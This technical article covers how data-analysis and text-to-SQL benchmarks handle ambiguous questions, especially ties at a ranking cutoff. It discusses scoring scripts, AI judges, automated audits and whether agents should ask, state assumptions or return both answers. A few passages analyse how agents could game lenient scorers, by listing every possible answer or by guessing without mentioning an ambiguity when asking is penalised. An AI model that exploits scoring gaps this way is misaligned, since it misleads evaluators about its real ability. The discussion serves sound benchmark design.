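ROSE with o3 disagreed with the experts on 29 of the BIRD queries and was stricter in 26 of them. Its most common reason was that a query gave the right answer only on the current data. For example, one query counted loans when the question asked for accounts, which gives the right number until an account has two matching loans. ROSE's judgment is arguably the better one there. Another 11 disagreements were about units and format, such as a query that returned a proportion when the question asked for a percentage.

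The agreement figures probably overstate how well ROSE handles open choices. Pei and colleagues kept only the queries on which two experts agreed, which removed many cases where the right verdict is in doubt. They also wrote the judge's instructions and ran the expert review, so the judge and the experts may share some conventions.

The AI judge's instructions settle several choices. One rule is that "after" a year includes that year, so an agent that takes "after 2010" to start in 2011, as most people would, could lose the mark. Scoring with an AI judge still depends on conventions, but they are written in a document that everyone can read and dispute.

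The accuracy of the labels also depends on the model. On BIRD, o3 labelled 16 questions as ambiguous, and people who checked the labels agreed with 75% of them. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 61, and only 28% were right.

Defog rejected GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 because of cost, delay and the risk that results would change as the model changed. Cost is now a minor concern, since ROSE costs less than a cent per query with o3, but changes in the model remain a problem. Pei's team attaches the model's name and date to every score, and will adopt a new default judge only if it agrees better with the experts on all four of the team's measures. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but scores from different judges still aren't directly comparable.

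Stored queries that treat ties as interchangeable are the better basis for a public ranking because anyone can repeat the calculation. An AI judge is most useful for finding rejected answers that a person should check, including those based on interpretations the question's author never considered.

### Marking scripts that ignore wrong extras

Ma and colleagues chose a more lenient rule for their Data Agent Benchmark. Agents answer in free text, and each question has its own script that searches the response for the reference answer. The rule depends on the type of answer:

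- **A number** passes if the response contains a value close enough to the reference.
- **A name** passes if it appears anywhere in the response.
- **A list** passes if every item on it appears.
- **Names with values**, such as books with their average ratings, pass if each value appears near its name.

For some names that have several valid forms, the scripts also allow small differences in spelling.

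An agent loses the mark if its answer is missing items, but not if it includes wrong extras. Ma and colleagues explain that detecting extras would take manual review or an AI judge, which would make the scoring slower or less predictable.

One-sided marking changes what an agent should do about a tie. For the three-way tie between Alder, Birch and Cedar, the outcomes are:

| Agent's response | Reference is Alder | Reference is all three |
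|---|---|---|
| One tied hero, picked at random | Passes one time in three | Fails |
| All three tied heroes | Passes | Passes |
| All four heroes, including Dune | Passes | Passes |

Returning every tied row is never worse than returning one, whichever interpretation the reference follows. An agent that answers the film question with both $2.00 and $1.50 would pass under either reference. The script happens to reward an agent that openly reports two interpretations, but it can't distinguish that response from a list of guesses. It would also pass the answer "The tallest hero is Birch, not Alder" if the reference is Alder.

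Xiao and Cai tested a similar weakness in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks. In one task, an agent has to tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether their budgets cover it. They wrote replies that gave the right totals but left out the budget decisions or reversed them, and the official scorer gave these replies full credit.

A scorer that searches free text can also reject correct answers. In LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, a scorer for tax questions deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models on the 96 questions that Xiao and Cai rescored.

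Spider 2.0 partly guards against wrong extras in text answers with an optional list of strings that must not appear. The list could include Dune, but whoever writes it has to predict which wrong names an agent might add. A more general solution is to have the agent submit its final answer as a table or list, separate from its explanation. A program can then check for extra items as easily as for missing ones.

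## How to write a question and its tie rule so that one answer is right

When a question has more than one right answer, a benchmark needs extra queries, scripts or judges to accept them all. The question writer can often avoid this by checking the data for a tie and adding a few words to the question.

### Testing the data for a tie

Sort the rows from the highest value to the lowest and call the values v<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ v<sub>n</sub>. A question about the top k rows, where k is less than n, has a tie at the cutoff exactly when:

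v<sub>k</sub> = v<sub>k+1</sub>

To find a tie at the cutoff, the author only needs to compare v<sub>k</sub> and v<sub>k+1</sub>. If a row on the list has the same value as a row left off it, all the values between them in the sorted order are equal too, including v<sub>k</sub> and v<sub>k+1</sub>. For "the highest", k is 1, so the author compares the top two values. For "the lowest", the author sorts in ascending order and again compares the first two.

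One of the requests that Xu and colleagues wrote for Spider's film-rental database is for the top ten films by number of copies in the inventory. This query fetches the tenth and eleventh values:

```sql
SELECT copies
FROM (SELECT film_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
      FROM inventory
      GROUP BY film_id) AS counts
ORDER BY copies DESC
LIMIT 2 OFFSET 9
```

`OFFSET 9` skips nine rows, and `LIMIT 2` keeps the tenth and eleventh. Their values are equal, so the answer has 10 rows without the extra tied films or 72 with them. If all 72 films have the same number of copies, there are more than 500 billion ways to choose ten of them.

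The test has to use the same values as the reference query, so if that query leaves out missing values or rounds before it ranks, the test must do so too. It also has to allow a small tolerance when it compares decimals. If the scorer runs each query on several databases, as Spider's does, the author has to run the test on each of them.

A tie above the cutoff, such as between second and third place, leaves the order of the first k rows undetermined but doesn't change which rows they are. An author who wants to score the order therefore has to check every neighbouring pair down to the cutoff for ties. A tie at the cutoff doesn't affect the answer if the tied rows give the same output, as when the question asks for a publisher and both tied heroes have the same one.

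Software can run these checks on a whole database. Before choosing what to test, Xu's system lists the columns with ties, missing values or repeated matches in a join. All 12 databases in the study had at least two kinds of data where an unstated choice changes an answer, so a question writer should expect to find some.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Words to add | What the author must check |
|---|---|---|
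| Return all tied rows | "Include every film tied with the tenth" | The longer list is still a sensible answer |
| Break the tie | "If films tie, choose those with the lowest IDs" | The second criterion has no tie of its own at the cutoff |
| Accept any tied row | "If films tie for the last places, choose any of them" | The scorer treats tied rows as interchangeable |
| Remove the tie | A different number, measure or group of rows | The new question passes the tie test |

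Returning all tied rows is the best default because the asker gets the complete answer and ordinary scoring against one stored result still works. For some purposes, though, the question writer needs to break the tie. For example, a shop with ten spaces in its window can't use a list of 72 films.

A second criterion breaks the tie only if it separates the last row on the list from the first row off it. If s is the second value, the question's author has to sort by both values and check that the pairs (v<sub>k</sub>, s<sub>k</sub>) and (v<sub>k+1</sub>, s<sub>k+1</sub>) differ. A table's ID column works because its values can't repeat, as titles and surnames can. A more meaningful criterion, such as how often customers rent each film, may be closer to what a real asker wants, but it can also tie, so it is safest to add the ID as a third criterion.

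The tie-breaking criterion has to appear in the question as well as in the query. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden sort column as its example of a faulty instruction. The prompt asks the agent to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order, which depends on a second column that the prompt never names.

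The author can often remove a tie by moving the cutoff. If eighth place has a higher value than ninth, the author can ask for the top eight. The author can also rank by a measure with fewer ties, such as the income from each film. Editing the data works too, but one database usually serves many questions, and the author would have to rerun the reference queries for all of them. A benchmark without any ties also can't test how agents handle them.

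### The film question in three exact versions

Xu's original request also included each film's share of all copies. The versions below omit the share to keep the queries short, and none of them specifies an order.

*List the IDs and numbers of copies of the ten films with the most copies in the inventory. Include every other film that has as many copies as the tenth.*

```sql
SELECT film_id, copies
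FROM (SELECT film_id, COUNT(*) AS copies,
             RANK() OVER (ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC) AS place
      FROM inventory
      GROUP BY film_id) AS ranked
WHERE place <= 10
```

This returns 72 rows.

*List the IDs and numbers of copies of the ten films with the most copies in the inventory. If films tie for the last places, choose those with the lowest IDs.*

```sql
SELECT film_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
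FROM inventory
GROUP BY film_id
ORDER BY copies DESC, film_id
LIMIT 10
```

Exactly one set of ten films now fits, and it stays the same if the database software changes or someone reloads the table.

*List the IDs and numbers of copies of ten films with the most copies in the inventory. If films tie for the last places, choose any of them.*

```sql
SELECT film_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
FROM inventory
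GROUP BY film_id
ORDER BY copies DESC
LIMIT 10
```

The stored result for this version is only one of the right answers, so the scorer has to accept other tied films in the last places. Changing "ten films" to "exactly ten films" would specify how many films to return but not which ones, so the scorer would still have to accept these alternatives.

### Other details to settle

A tie is one of several things that can leave a question with two answers. Most of the examples below come from Xu's collection and test requests.

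| Detail | Wording that leaves it open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unit | "How many different degrees are offered?" | "How many different degree names are there?" |
| Missing values | Average points "for each death country" | "Leave out players with no recorded death country" |
| Cutoff | "Using 3.98 as the cutoff" | "3.98 or more" |
| Aggregation level | "The average short interest" for a type of order | "Average the transactions' own averages, so that each transaction counts once" |
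| Column meant | "Schools in Riverside" | "Schools in Riverside County" |
| Rounding | "What is the average?" | "Give the average to two decimal places" |
| Output columns | "Which films?" | "Give each film's ID and title" |

The degrees question can be read in two ways even though it contains the word "different", because several programmes can lead to a degree with the same name, and a reader can count either names or programmes. In the Riverside question, filtering by school district gives six rows, filtering by city gives seven, and filtering by county gives sixty.

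Some everyday words for limits show more clearly than others whether the limit itself counts. Two researchers on Xu's team rejected 15 test requests because they judged that words such as "passes" and "clears" already excluded the limit, but they kept "upwards of" because it could be read either way. A question writer can avoid this ambiguity by using "or more" to include the limit or "more than" to exclude it.

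Questions that depend on the current date need particular care because their answers can change. For some BIRD questions, the evidence defines a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth, so the right answer changes every January. Running the reference query and the agent's query on the same day hides the problem, but a stored result goes out of date. Ma and colleagues avoid this in a question about "the past 6 quarters" by telling the agent to assume that today is 26 October 2022. However, that date falls early in a quarter, and the wording leaves unclear whether the unfinished quarter counts. Giving the first and last day of the period would make this clear.

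The data has to stay fixed as well. Ma's team left out questions that depend on live outside services because their answers can change. Wang's audit treats a prompt about the past state of a live source as faulty if the benchmark doesn't include a frozen copy. The fault is minor if standard tools can recover the old version and major if they can't. Authors should publish the database with the questions, give it a version number and repeat the tie test whenever they release a new version.

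### What an exact description achieves

When Xu's team replaced 100 BIRD questions with exact descriptions of their reference queries, four models' accuracy rose from 49–74% to 96–100%. Each model could therefore write almost all of the reference queries when the question described them exactly.

This gap reflects more than ambiguity. Some of it comes from unstated output columns, although accepting extra or reordered columns closed only part of it. The description also lays out the steps of the calculation, so a model that plans badly doesn't have to work them out itself.

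A description also carries over the reference query's mistakes. Suppose the question is about grades 1 through 12, but the description specifies ranking schools by the column for kindergarten through grade 12. A model that follows the description will match the faulty reference and score a point, so part of the gain in score comes from repeating errors.

The team's collection of 202 earlier failures gives a rough idea of how common each kind is. In 110 of them, the agent had to choose between meanings. The wording settled that choice in 53 cases and left it open in 57, a little over a quarter of the total. Another 61 failures differed only in the form of the output, 27 looked like errors in the reference, and the reviewers could not place four.

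The gap between scores on the original wording and on the description can also miss underspecified questions. If a model happens to pick the same interpretation as the reference, it scores a point with either, and the question adds nothing to the gap. The gap is best read as a limit on how much these models' scores could rise with better wording, not as a count of underspecified questions.

### Does exact wording give the method away?

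An author might reasonably object that a fully specified question is unnatural and leaves the agent little to do except translate it into SQL. Few people would list joins and tie rules when asking for the tallest superhero. Working out what to calculate is a large part of a data agent's job, and a benchmark on which every model scores 96–100% can't distinguish good agents from mediocre ones.

The objection holds for exact descriptions, but an author can settle the open choices with less detail. "Include every film tied with the tenth" determines which films belong in the answer. The agent still has to find the inventory table, count its rows by film and write a query that doesn't drop any of the tied films.

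A useful rule is to add a detail to a question only if leaving it out allows two different results and the agent can't look it up. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar instruction to AI models that audit benchmarks. They should ignore missing file and column names, which an agent can discover, and report missing thresholds or methods, which it can't.

An author can also include unnecessary instructions. In one of Tu's examples, experts revising a biology question told agents to report a difference as a decimal, not a percentage. The scorer already accepted both, so the extra sentence only made the question longer.

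A question can state every requirement and still be in ordinary English. Xu's team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrite exact descriptions of 382 generated queries as natural requests, and another model checked that no requirement was left out. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol scored about two points lower on the natural requests than on the descriptions, and the two smaller models scored higher. The requests don't read like queries translated into English, though they are still longer and tidier than most people's questions.

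Adding a sentence to an existing question is safer than rewriting the question. Xu's team took 85 BIRD questions whose answer depends on a single choice and specified that choice in a sentence such as "If several rows tie at the cut-off, return all of them." Sonnet and Sol answered 58.2% correctly when this sentence followed the original question, but only 47.6% when a model first merged the two into a new question. The merged version usually kept the tie rule but dropped another detail. Adding a tie rule also seems to reveal little about the answer, since the models still failed about two in five questions when it followed the original, though some failures probably came from other details that the questions left out.

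### Separate documentation and paired questions

An author who wants to keep the question short can put the rules in a separate document that the agent can read. One sentence, such as "return all tied rows unless the question asks for a fixed number", could cover a whole dataset.

Many companies keep such rules in a semantic layer, software that stores an agreed formula for each business measure. Xu and colleagues point out that a semantic layer covers the choices its designers foresaw, usually formulas and counting units. Choices that arise in a single request, such as how to handle a tie, tend to remain open, so a benchmark that relies on documentation needs an explicit rule for ties.

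The reference queries have to follow the documentation too. Xu's team found a BIRD question whose evidence specifies `BETWEEN 121 AND 130`, which includes both endpoints, while the reference query excludes them. An agent that follows the evidence could be marked wrong.

General notes can also mislead an agent. Ma's team supplied a file of hints with each dataset, mainly about faults the team had added to the data. Without the hints, one agent's accuracy fell by four points, but the other two agents' rose by one and two points. On one question about customer records, an agent found the right answer and then abandoned it because of a hint about mismatched IDs that applied only to other questions. A tie rule is easier to apply correctly if it names the questions it covers.

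Another option is to publish questions in sets like those of Xu's team, with an open version and a specific version for each interpretation. This requires more writing and at least two reference queries per question.

The versions also have to match in everything except the choice. When Xu's team had an AI model write the requests directly for 60 tasks, the versions kept their shared requirements in only 32 cases. With a written plan that listed what had to stay the same, they kept them in 52. Human authors may be more careful, but a list of shared requirements takes little effort to write and would help them too.

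### Having other people solve the questions

Question writers have trouble noticing what they have left out because they already know what they meant. Tu and colleagues give an example from BixBench, a benchmark of biology data questions. One question asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly, but the reference solution first drops two samples that the question never mentions. The experts who later reviewed the question left this unchanged, while all five AI models that Tu's team used as auditors flagged it.

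The simplest check is to have someone else answer the question without seeing the reference answer. In the Data Agent Benchmark, two authors wrote each question together with its answer and scoring script. Two reviewers then solved every question separately and compared their results. Disagreements about the questions or data came almost entirely from ambiguous wording. The team reworded those questions and gave each revision to another author, repeating this until the intended answer was clear. Building a dataset, including this checking, took about 50 hours on average.

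Reviewers who solve a question independently can easily miss a tie. One of the benchmark's questions asks for the top five businesses in Los Angeles by average rating, without any tie rule. Two reviewers who each sort the same database and keep five rows may well get the same five and never learn whether a sixth business ties with the fifth. The author should run the tie test first, then give the reviewers a small copy of the data that contains a tie, so that they have to decide how to handle it. If they decide differently, the question needs a tie rule.

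### What the BixBench revisions changed

Experts reviewed 50 BixBench questions and revised 17 of them. Tu's team divided the changes into 24 issues so that an author could fix each one on its own. Twenty-one were in the instructions and three were in the reference solutions.

Several are the same choices that cause trouble in BIRD:

| Wording in BixBench | What it left open |
|---|---|
| "Average density" | The density of the whole genome or the mean of the chromosomes' densities |
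| "Sites" | Different places in the genome or rows in the data |
| "Benign" | Whether to include variants labelled "likely benign" |
| "Proportion" of certain genes in a pathway | Whether to divide by all such genes or by the size of the pathway |

The count of 21 may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the issues. In their audits, Tu's team tells the AI models to blame the instructions whenever a problem could lie in either the instructions or the reference solution. If the team sorted the experts' changes the same way, some of the 21 could also count as faults in the reference. A question writer can often fix either kind of fault by adding a sentence to the question, since that can make an unusual reference correct.

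### Audits by checklist and by AI model

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a fixed list of things for human reviewers to inspect. Wang and colleagues describe it as covering task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. A missing tie rule can affect both kinds of validity, because the task doesn't determine one answer and a good answer can be scored as wrong. The checklist's weakness is that experts have to apply it by hand, one benchmark at a time.

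Wang's team automated the work in May 2026. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's prompt, reference answer and scoring code. It then graded any faults by judging whether, if five experienced developers were given only the prompt, most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The prompt is sufficient, even if the task is hard |
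| 1 | A competent developer can work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort |
| 2 | The prompt leaves out or obscures something that expertise can't supply, or the tests don't fit the task |

The scale separates difficulty from ambiguity, but "most" is too weak a standard for ties. If three out of five developers would keep one row and the reference does the same, most of them follow the expected interpretation, but the other two are marked wrong despite being careful. A stricter rule in the audit's instructions suits data questions better. It counts a task as faulty if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about the request and the tests accept only one interpretation.

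The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. In DABstep, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, it reported major faults in 120 of 450 tasks and only minor ones in 107. People checked 56 of the major findings from widely used benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partly correct ones. An author should therefore read each finding before changing a question. The audit cost about 60 cents a task on average, so auditing the roughly 1,530 questions in BIRD's development set would cost around $900.

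Several models together find more issues in questions than one model does. On the BixBench questions, Tu's best single model exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues, and five models together identified 20. All five missed an ambiguous "frequency ratio". The five-model audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings for 50 questions before anyone removed duplicates, and people need time to sort them.

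### Using agents' answers to find unclear wording

The answers that agents give can also show where a question is unclear. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, use this idea in an audit of coding benchmarks, including the 113 programming tasks of DeepSWE. They look for behaviour that the reference solution has but the prompt doesn't state and the official tests don't check. For each such requirement q, they calculate:

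ρ(q) = (models that usually omit q) ÷ (all models with solutions that pass the official tests)

If ρ is above one half, they attribute the omission to the prompt and don't count it against the agents. If ρ is one half or below, they conclude that a reader could have inferred the requirement. Counting models instead of attempts keeps a model with many attempts from dominating the result.

One DeepSWE task involves writing output to a file whose name may contain a colon. The reference solution handles such names, but many agents' programs don't, and the prompt doesn't make the requirement clear. Yao's team suggests adding two short sentences telling agents to split each entry only at its first colon and to treat everything after that colon as the destination. Like a tie rule in a superlative question, these sentences would tell agents which answer is right when the prompt otherwise allows more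 than one.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may omit something for other reasons, such as a shared misreading or having learned that untested behaviour earns no credit. The rule also depends on the reference being right, which makes it less reliable for data questions. For BIRD's question about how many banned cards have a white border, all four of Xu's models counted cards, while the reference counts rows. Anyone applying a majority rule would conclude that the wording is at fault, although "how many cards" is clear and the reference query needs correcting.

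The rule can also pass an underspecified question. If most models return exactly ten films and so does the reference, ρ is low and the question passes, even though its wording also allows returning all 72.

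## Asking, stating the assumption or returning both answers

When a data agent notices that a question has more than one interpretation, it can ask the user which one they mean, answer under one and state which, or return an answer for each. A benchmark could reward any of these behaviours instead of rewarding an agent that happens to pick the same interpretation as the reference answer.

Take the earlier request for the top ten films by number of copies in stock, where ties extend the list to 72.

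| Behaviour | The agent's reply | What a scorer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A question: all 72 films, or exactly ten? | The question is about the tie, and the final answer follows the user's reply |
| State the assumption | Ten films, with a note that others tie with the tenth and that the agent chose those with the lowest IDs | The list is correct under that rule, and the note matches the query |
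| Return both | All 72 films, with ten of them marked as the shorter list | Each list is correct under its own interpretation |

Returning both answers is easy here because the longer list contains the shorter one. That doesn't work for a vague phrase such as "old and new employees", so the agent has to ask for a dividing date or choose one and state it.

How much harm a wrong answer does should decide between asking and stating an assumption. Suppose a share p of users mean the stated interpretation, and a share m of the others overlook the note. If a turn of conversation costs T and acting on the wrong answer costs H, the average costs are:

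asking: T

stating the assumption: (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × T + m × H]

If 70% of users mean the interpretation the agent assumes, and half of the others miss the agent's note about it, asking is better than stating the assumption when a wrong answer is worse for the user than about six extra turns of conversation. A wrong figure in a financial report easily meets that threshold, but a wrong answer to a casual question about superheroes probably doesn't. If nobody is there to reply, as with a report that runs overnight, the agent has to state its assumption or return both answers.

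An agent that can run queries should compare the results of each reading before it asks the user anything. For most of the open BIRD questions that Xu's team ran both ways, the results were the same, so asking the user would not have changed the answer at the time.

### What three products document

Snowflake's Cortex Analyst turns business questions into SQL. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, a response can contain a query or a list of suggested questions, but never both. Suggestions appear only if the question was ambiguous and the product could not return a query. In the documented example of an answer, the query comes with text that begins "We interpreted your question as". The product therefore either states an assumption or asks the user to choose.

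In an account of the product's design, Snowflake (2024) explained that "What was the best product last year?" can refer to several measures, and that it thought it better to reject such a question than to risk a misleading answer. But even one of the questions suggested in its documentation, "which company placed the most orders?", could result in a tie.

In Databricks' Genie, whoever sets up the agent decides when it should ask for clarification. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* tells them to specify the topic and missing details that should trigger a question, the requirement to ask before answering, and an example question. One sample instruction covers questions about sales performance that don't give a time range, sales channel or measure. This approach suits gaps that the person writing the instructions can foresee from a question's wording. A tie is harder to cover because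 "top ten films" looks complete until someone checks the data.

A written instruction to resolve ambiguity before answering may not be reliable. On Databricks' community forum, the user michael365 reported that such an instruction worked only some of the time. A Databricks employee replied that this can happen, especially when only plain text defines the behaviour.

Microsoft says its Fabric data agent rephrases the user's question "for clarity and structure" and then generates a query. Xu and colleagues interpret the documentation as leaving ambiguous questions to the instructions written by the agent's author. Microsoft's *Best practices for configuring your data agent* recommends defining terms with more than one meaning, such as "year" for a company with a separate fiscal year. Its sample instructions for a personnel agent include "Do not guess or assume answers" and tell the agent to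 refer employees to the HR department when information is unclear.

Fabric also limits a chat response to 25 rows, so an agent could write a query that correctly returns all 72 films and still show the user only some of them. For the response to be useful, the agent would have to tell the user that the list is incomplete and why it has more than ten films.

None of the three products, by default, reports an open choice and answers both interpretations, as Xu and colleagues point out.

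### Deciding first, then answering

Since models can usually compute an interpretation they fail to report, Xu's team designed a method that makes reporting a separate step. Its first phase works as follows:

1. One call to the model lists the interpretations of the request, writing each as a complete request.
2. If there is only one, a second call answers it.
3. If there are several, the model answers up to four of them, each in its own call.
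4. The system runs all the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once.

The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives. Step 4 hides choices that don't change the answer. For example, if no films tie at the cutoff, the two lists match and the user sees only one.

The team tested the method with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 150 new AMBROSIA questions per model and 111 of its own request sets. The table shows the average across the two models. Coverage is the share of open requests for which a method returned every interpretation. Precision is the share of queries that were correct when the request was clear.

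| Method | AMBROSIA: coverage | Precision | Calls | Generated sets: coverage | Precision | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9% | 65% | 1 | 0% | 91% | 1 |
| One prompt asking for all interpretations | 24% | 55% | 1 | 50% | 89% | 1 |
| The same prompt three times | 31% | 54% | 3 | 59% | 87% | 3 |
| Disambiguate, then parse | 47% | 45% | 7.4 | 20% | 43% | 6.7 |
| Decide, then answer | 38% | 65% | 2.9 | 63% | 95% | 2.6 |
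| Decide, then search | 46% | 60% | 7.4 | 66% | 90% | 6.0 |

"Disambiguate, then parse", an earlier method by Saparina and Lapata, lists interpretations of a request and answers each one without first deciding whether the request is ambiguous. "Decide, then search" adds that decision. On AMBROSIA, the addition raised precision by 14 points and left coverage almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the decision itself caused the improvement.

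The method still missed at least one interpretation for most of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. It also found an open choice in 10–14% of the specific requests, where the wording had settled the choice under test. These totals combine all types of choice, so they don't show how well the first call spots ties. It may often miss them, since the same models rarely mentioned ties when they answered in one call. If the first call doesn't include the longer list of films among its interpretations, the later steps can't recover it.

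### Fewer turns than asking

Xu's team also simulated a second turn, in which each simulated user stated the one interpretation they had in mind if the first response hadn't shown it. The team compared its method with a system that asks the user whenever the method's first call finds an open choice.

On AMBROSIA, with a fifth of the questions ambiguous, answering first took 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking, and 15 fewer than giving a single answer with a stated interpretation. On the generated sets, it took 41 and 22 fewer, respectively. Answering first also ended with the right answer more often than either alternative, but it used an extra 1.1 to 1.5 model calls per request.

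The saving on AMBROSIA was 35 turns, but only 20 questions were ambiguous. Asking about each of those would take at most 20 turns, so at least 15 of the turns saved must come from clear questions. A system that asked only when it needed to would therefore compare much better. In practice, agents don't ask that selectively, and in Ambig-DS they often asked about tasks with nothing missing.

Two features of the test favour showing answers. The simulated user always recognises the interpretation it means, while a real user may take the first number and stop reading. The turn count also excludes the time spent reading the alternatives. The team rebuilt the products' behaviour from their documentation without running the products, so the results compare ways of responding, not Cortex Analyst or Genie.

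### Adding the user's pick to the request

The second phase begins when the user chooses an interpretation. The system keeps the original request word for word and adds the chosen interpretation as one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

Products commonly write a new question instead. In an example from Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, a user asks about revenue growth in Asia in 2021 and then asks, "What about North America?" The product turns the follow-up into a complete question about North America in 2021. This is convenient for a short question, but every rewrite can lose a detail.

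Xu's team measured the loss on 363 interpretations with all four of its models. With the added clause, the models computed 80.7% of the interpretations correctly, about the same share as when the request was specific from the start. Two kinds of rewrite scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower. When a rewrite led to a wrong result, it had left out the choice in only 12% of cases. In the rest it had left out something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join.

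In the BIRD test described earlier, adding a sentence to the original question also worked better than merging it into a new question, and the gap was largest for ties. A user who explains how to handle a tie could therefore still get a wrong answer if the system drops another requirement while rewriting the question.

### Benchmarks with a simulated user

A benchmark that rewards asking questions needs a user to answer them. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,420 data-analysis problems, uses an AI model to simulate that user. The problems come from published articles, notebooks and papers, and AI agents wrote code that reproduces each published answer. The simulated user can see the code but not the answer, and it gives details only when the assistant asks.

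In one example, the question is how budget relates to rating for low-budget horror films. The published correlation is −0.1259, which the code reproduces by treating films under $1,000,000 as low-budget. An assistant that asks about the threshold learns this cutoff. An assistant that states a reasonable assumption of $5,000,000 will probably get a different correlation, and the conversation ends once it gives a final answer. An assistant is therefore more likely to be marked correct if it asks than if it states an assumption, however clearly.

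OpenAI's o3 did best, 8.6 points ahead of the next system, but scored only 54% on problems whose code had taken three or more attempts to write. Longer conversations didn't reliably raise scores, since GPT-4.1 came close to the best scores with many more turns, but Gemini 1.5 Pro also had long conversations and scored lower. These models are now old, but the results show why a benchmark shouldn't treat the number of questions an agent asks as a sign of skill.

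Every task in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires clarification. To build the benchmark, 12 annotators took clear database tasks and made them ambiguous. Each ambiguity is linked to the part of the reference query that resolves it, such as `age > 80` for "elderly people". Each of the 600 tasks in the full set has about four ambiguities. It also has a follow-up task, which the model sees only if it solves the first task.

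The simulated user first sorts the model's question into one of three types. It uses the linked SQL to answer questions about a planned ambiguity, uses the reference query to answer other reasonable questions, and refuses requests for the solution. Simulators without this sorting step failed on up to 67% of the questions they should have refused, compared with as few as 2.7% with it. Across seven models, success rates with this simulator also correlated more strongly with success rates with human experts (0.84, up from 0.61), though seven models is a small sample.

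The benchmark has two settings. In one, the model follows a fixed conversation, and in the other it decides when to question the user, explore the database or submit a query.

| Model | Conversation: first task solved | Conversation: both solved | Agent: first task solved | Agent: both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
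| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |

GPT-5 was the worst of the seven models at the first task in conversation and the best as an agent. Its success rate rose significantly when Huo's team gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, so part of its trouble was in asking for clarification rather than writing SQL.

The benchmark's conventions remain even with a simulated user. If an agent asks how to handle a tie and the reference query ends in `LIMIT 1`, the simulator will presumably answer that the user wants one row, even if the annotator never thought about ties. This is still fairer than hiding the convention, because the agent can learn it by asking.

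The scoring can also ignore what the agent learned by asking. By default, BIRD-Interact's script for analytical questions removes rounding and the keyword `DISTINCT` from both queries before comparing their results. An agent might use a turn to ask how many decimals to show, one of the planned ambiguities, without improving its score. If the script also removes `DISTINCT` inside a count, it can't distinguish a count of accounts from a count of transactions.

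### Listing every alternative and asking every time

If a benchmark rewards only coverage, an agent can list every answer it can think of. If the benchmark lets the agent ask questions without penalty, the agent can ask one before every task. Neither strategy requires the agent to recognise an open choice, and both would annoy a real user.

To discourage long lists of answers, an evaluation can include clear requests and penalize extra answers to them. An agent that returns four different answers to a clear request has a precision of at most 25%. The false-alarm count in Xu's tests also penalizes an agent that adds a vague warning to every response, because calling a settled choice open counts as a false alarm. That count covers only the choice under test. In 4–20 of 204 specific requests, depending on the model, the response offered an alternative on some other point, and precision counts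 those extra queries too.

For needless questions, the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a share s of questions have an open choice, a guess matches the reference with probability p, and each question to the user costs c. If the agent makes no other mistakes, its average score is:

asking every time: 1 − c

never asking: 1 − s × (1 − p)

asking only about open choices: 1 − s × c

If some questions are clear, any penalty for asking makes it better to ask only about the unclear ones than to ask every time. But asking about the unclear ones beats guessing only if the penalty, c, is less than 1 − p, where p is the chance that the guess is right. With two equally likely interpretations, the penalty must be less than half the value of a right answer. If it is more than half, the agent scores best by guessing without mentioning the ambiguity.

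BIRD-Interact uses a budget instead. In the conversational setting, a model may take as many clarification turns as the task has planned ambiguities, plus three by default, with no penalty for using the extra turns. Since every task needs clarification, asking first is never a mistake. In the agent setting, questions and other actions share one budget, so a wasted question leaves less for exploring the database. ConDABench is more lenient, with a separate conversation rating that is lower for repetition and unnecessary responses. But assistants also get credit for seeking clarification, whether or not the request is unclear.

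Xu and colleagues suggest turning their measures into a training reward. A model would earn credit on an open request only if it returned both interpretations, and would lose credit for each alternative it added when the request was specific. This reward depends on correct labels. For example, the team labels the Spider question about "the name of the nation" as "settled", which is doubtful, and under that label a model would lose credit for telling the user about the tie.
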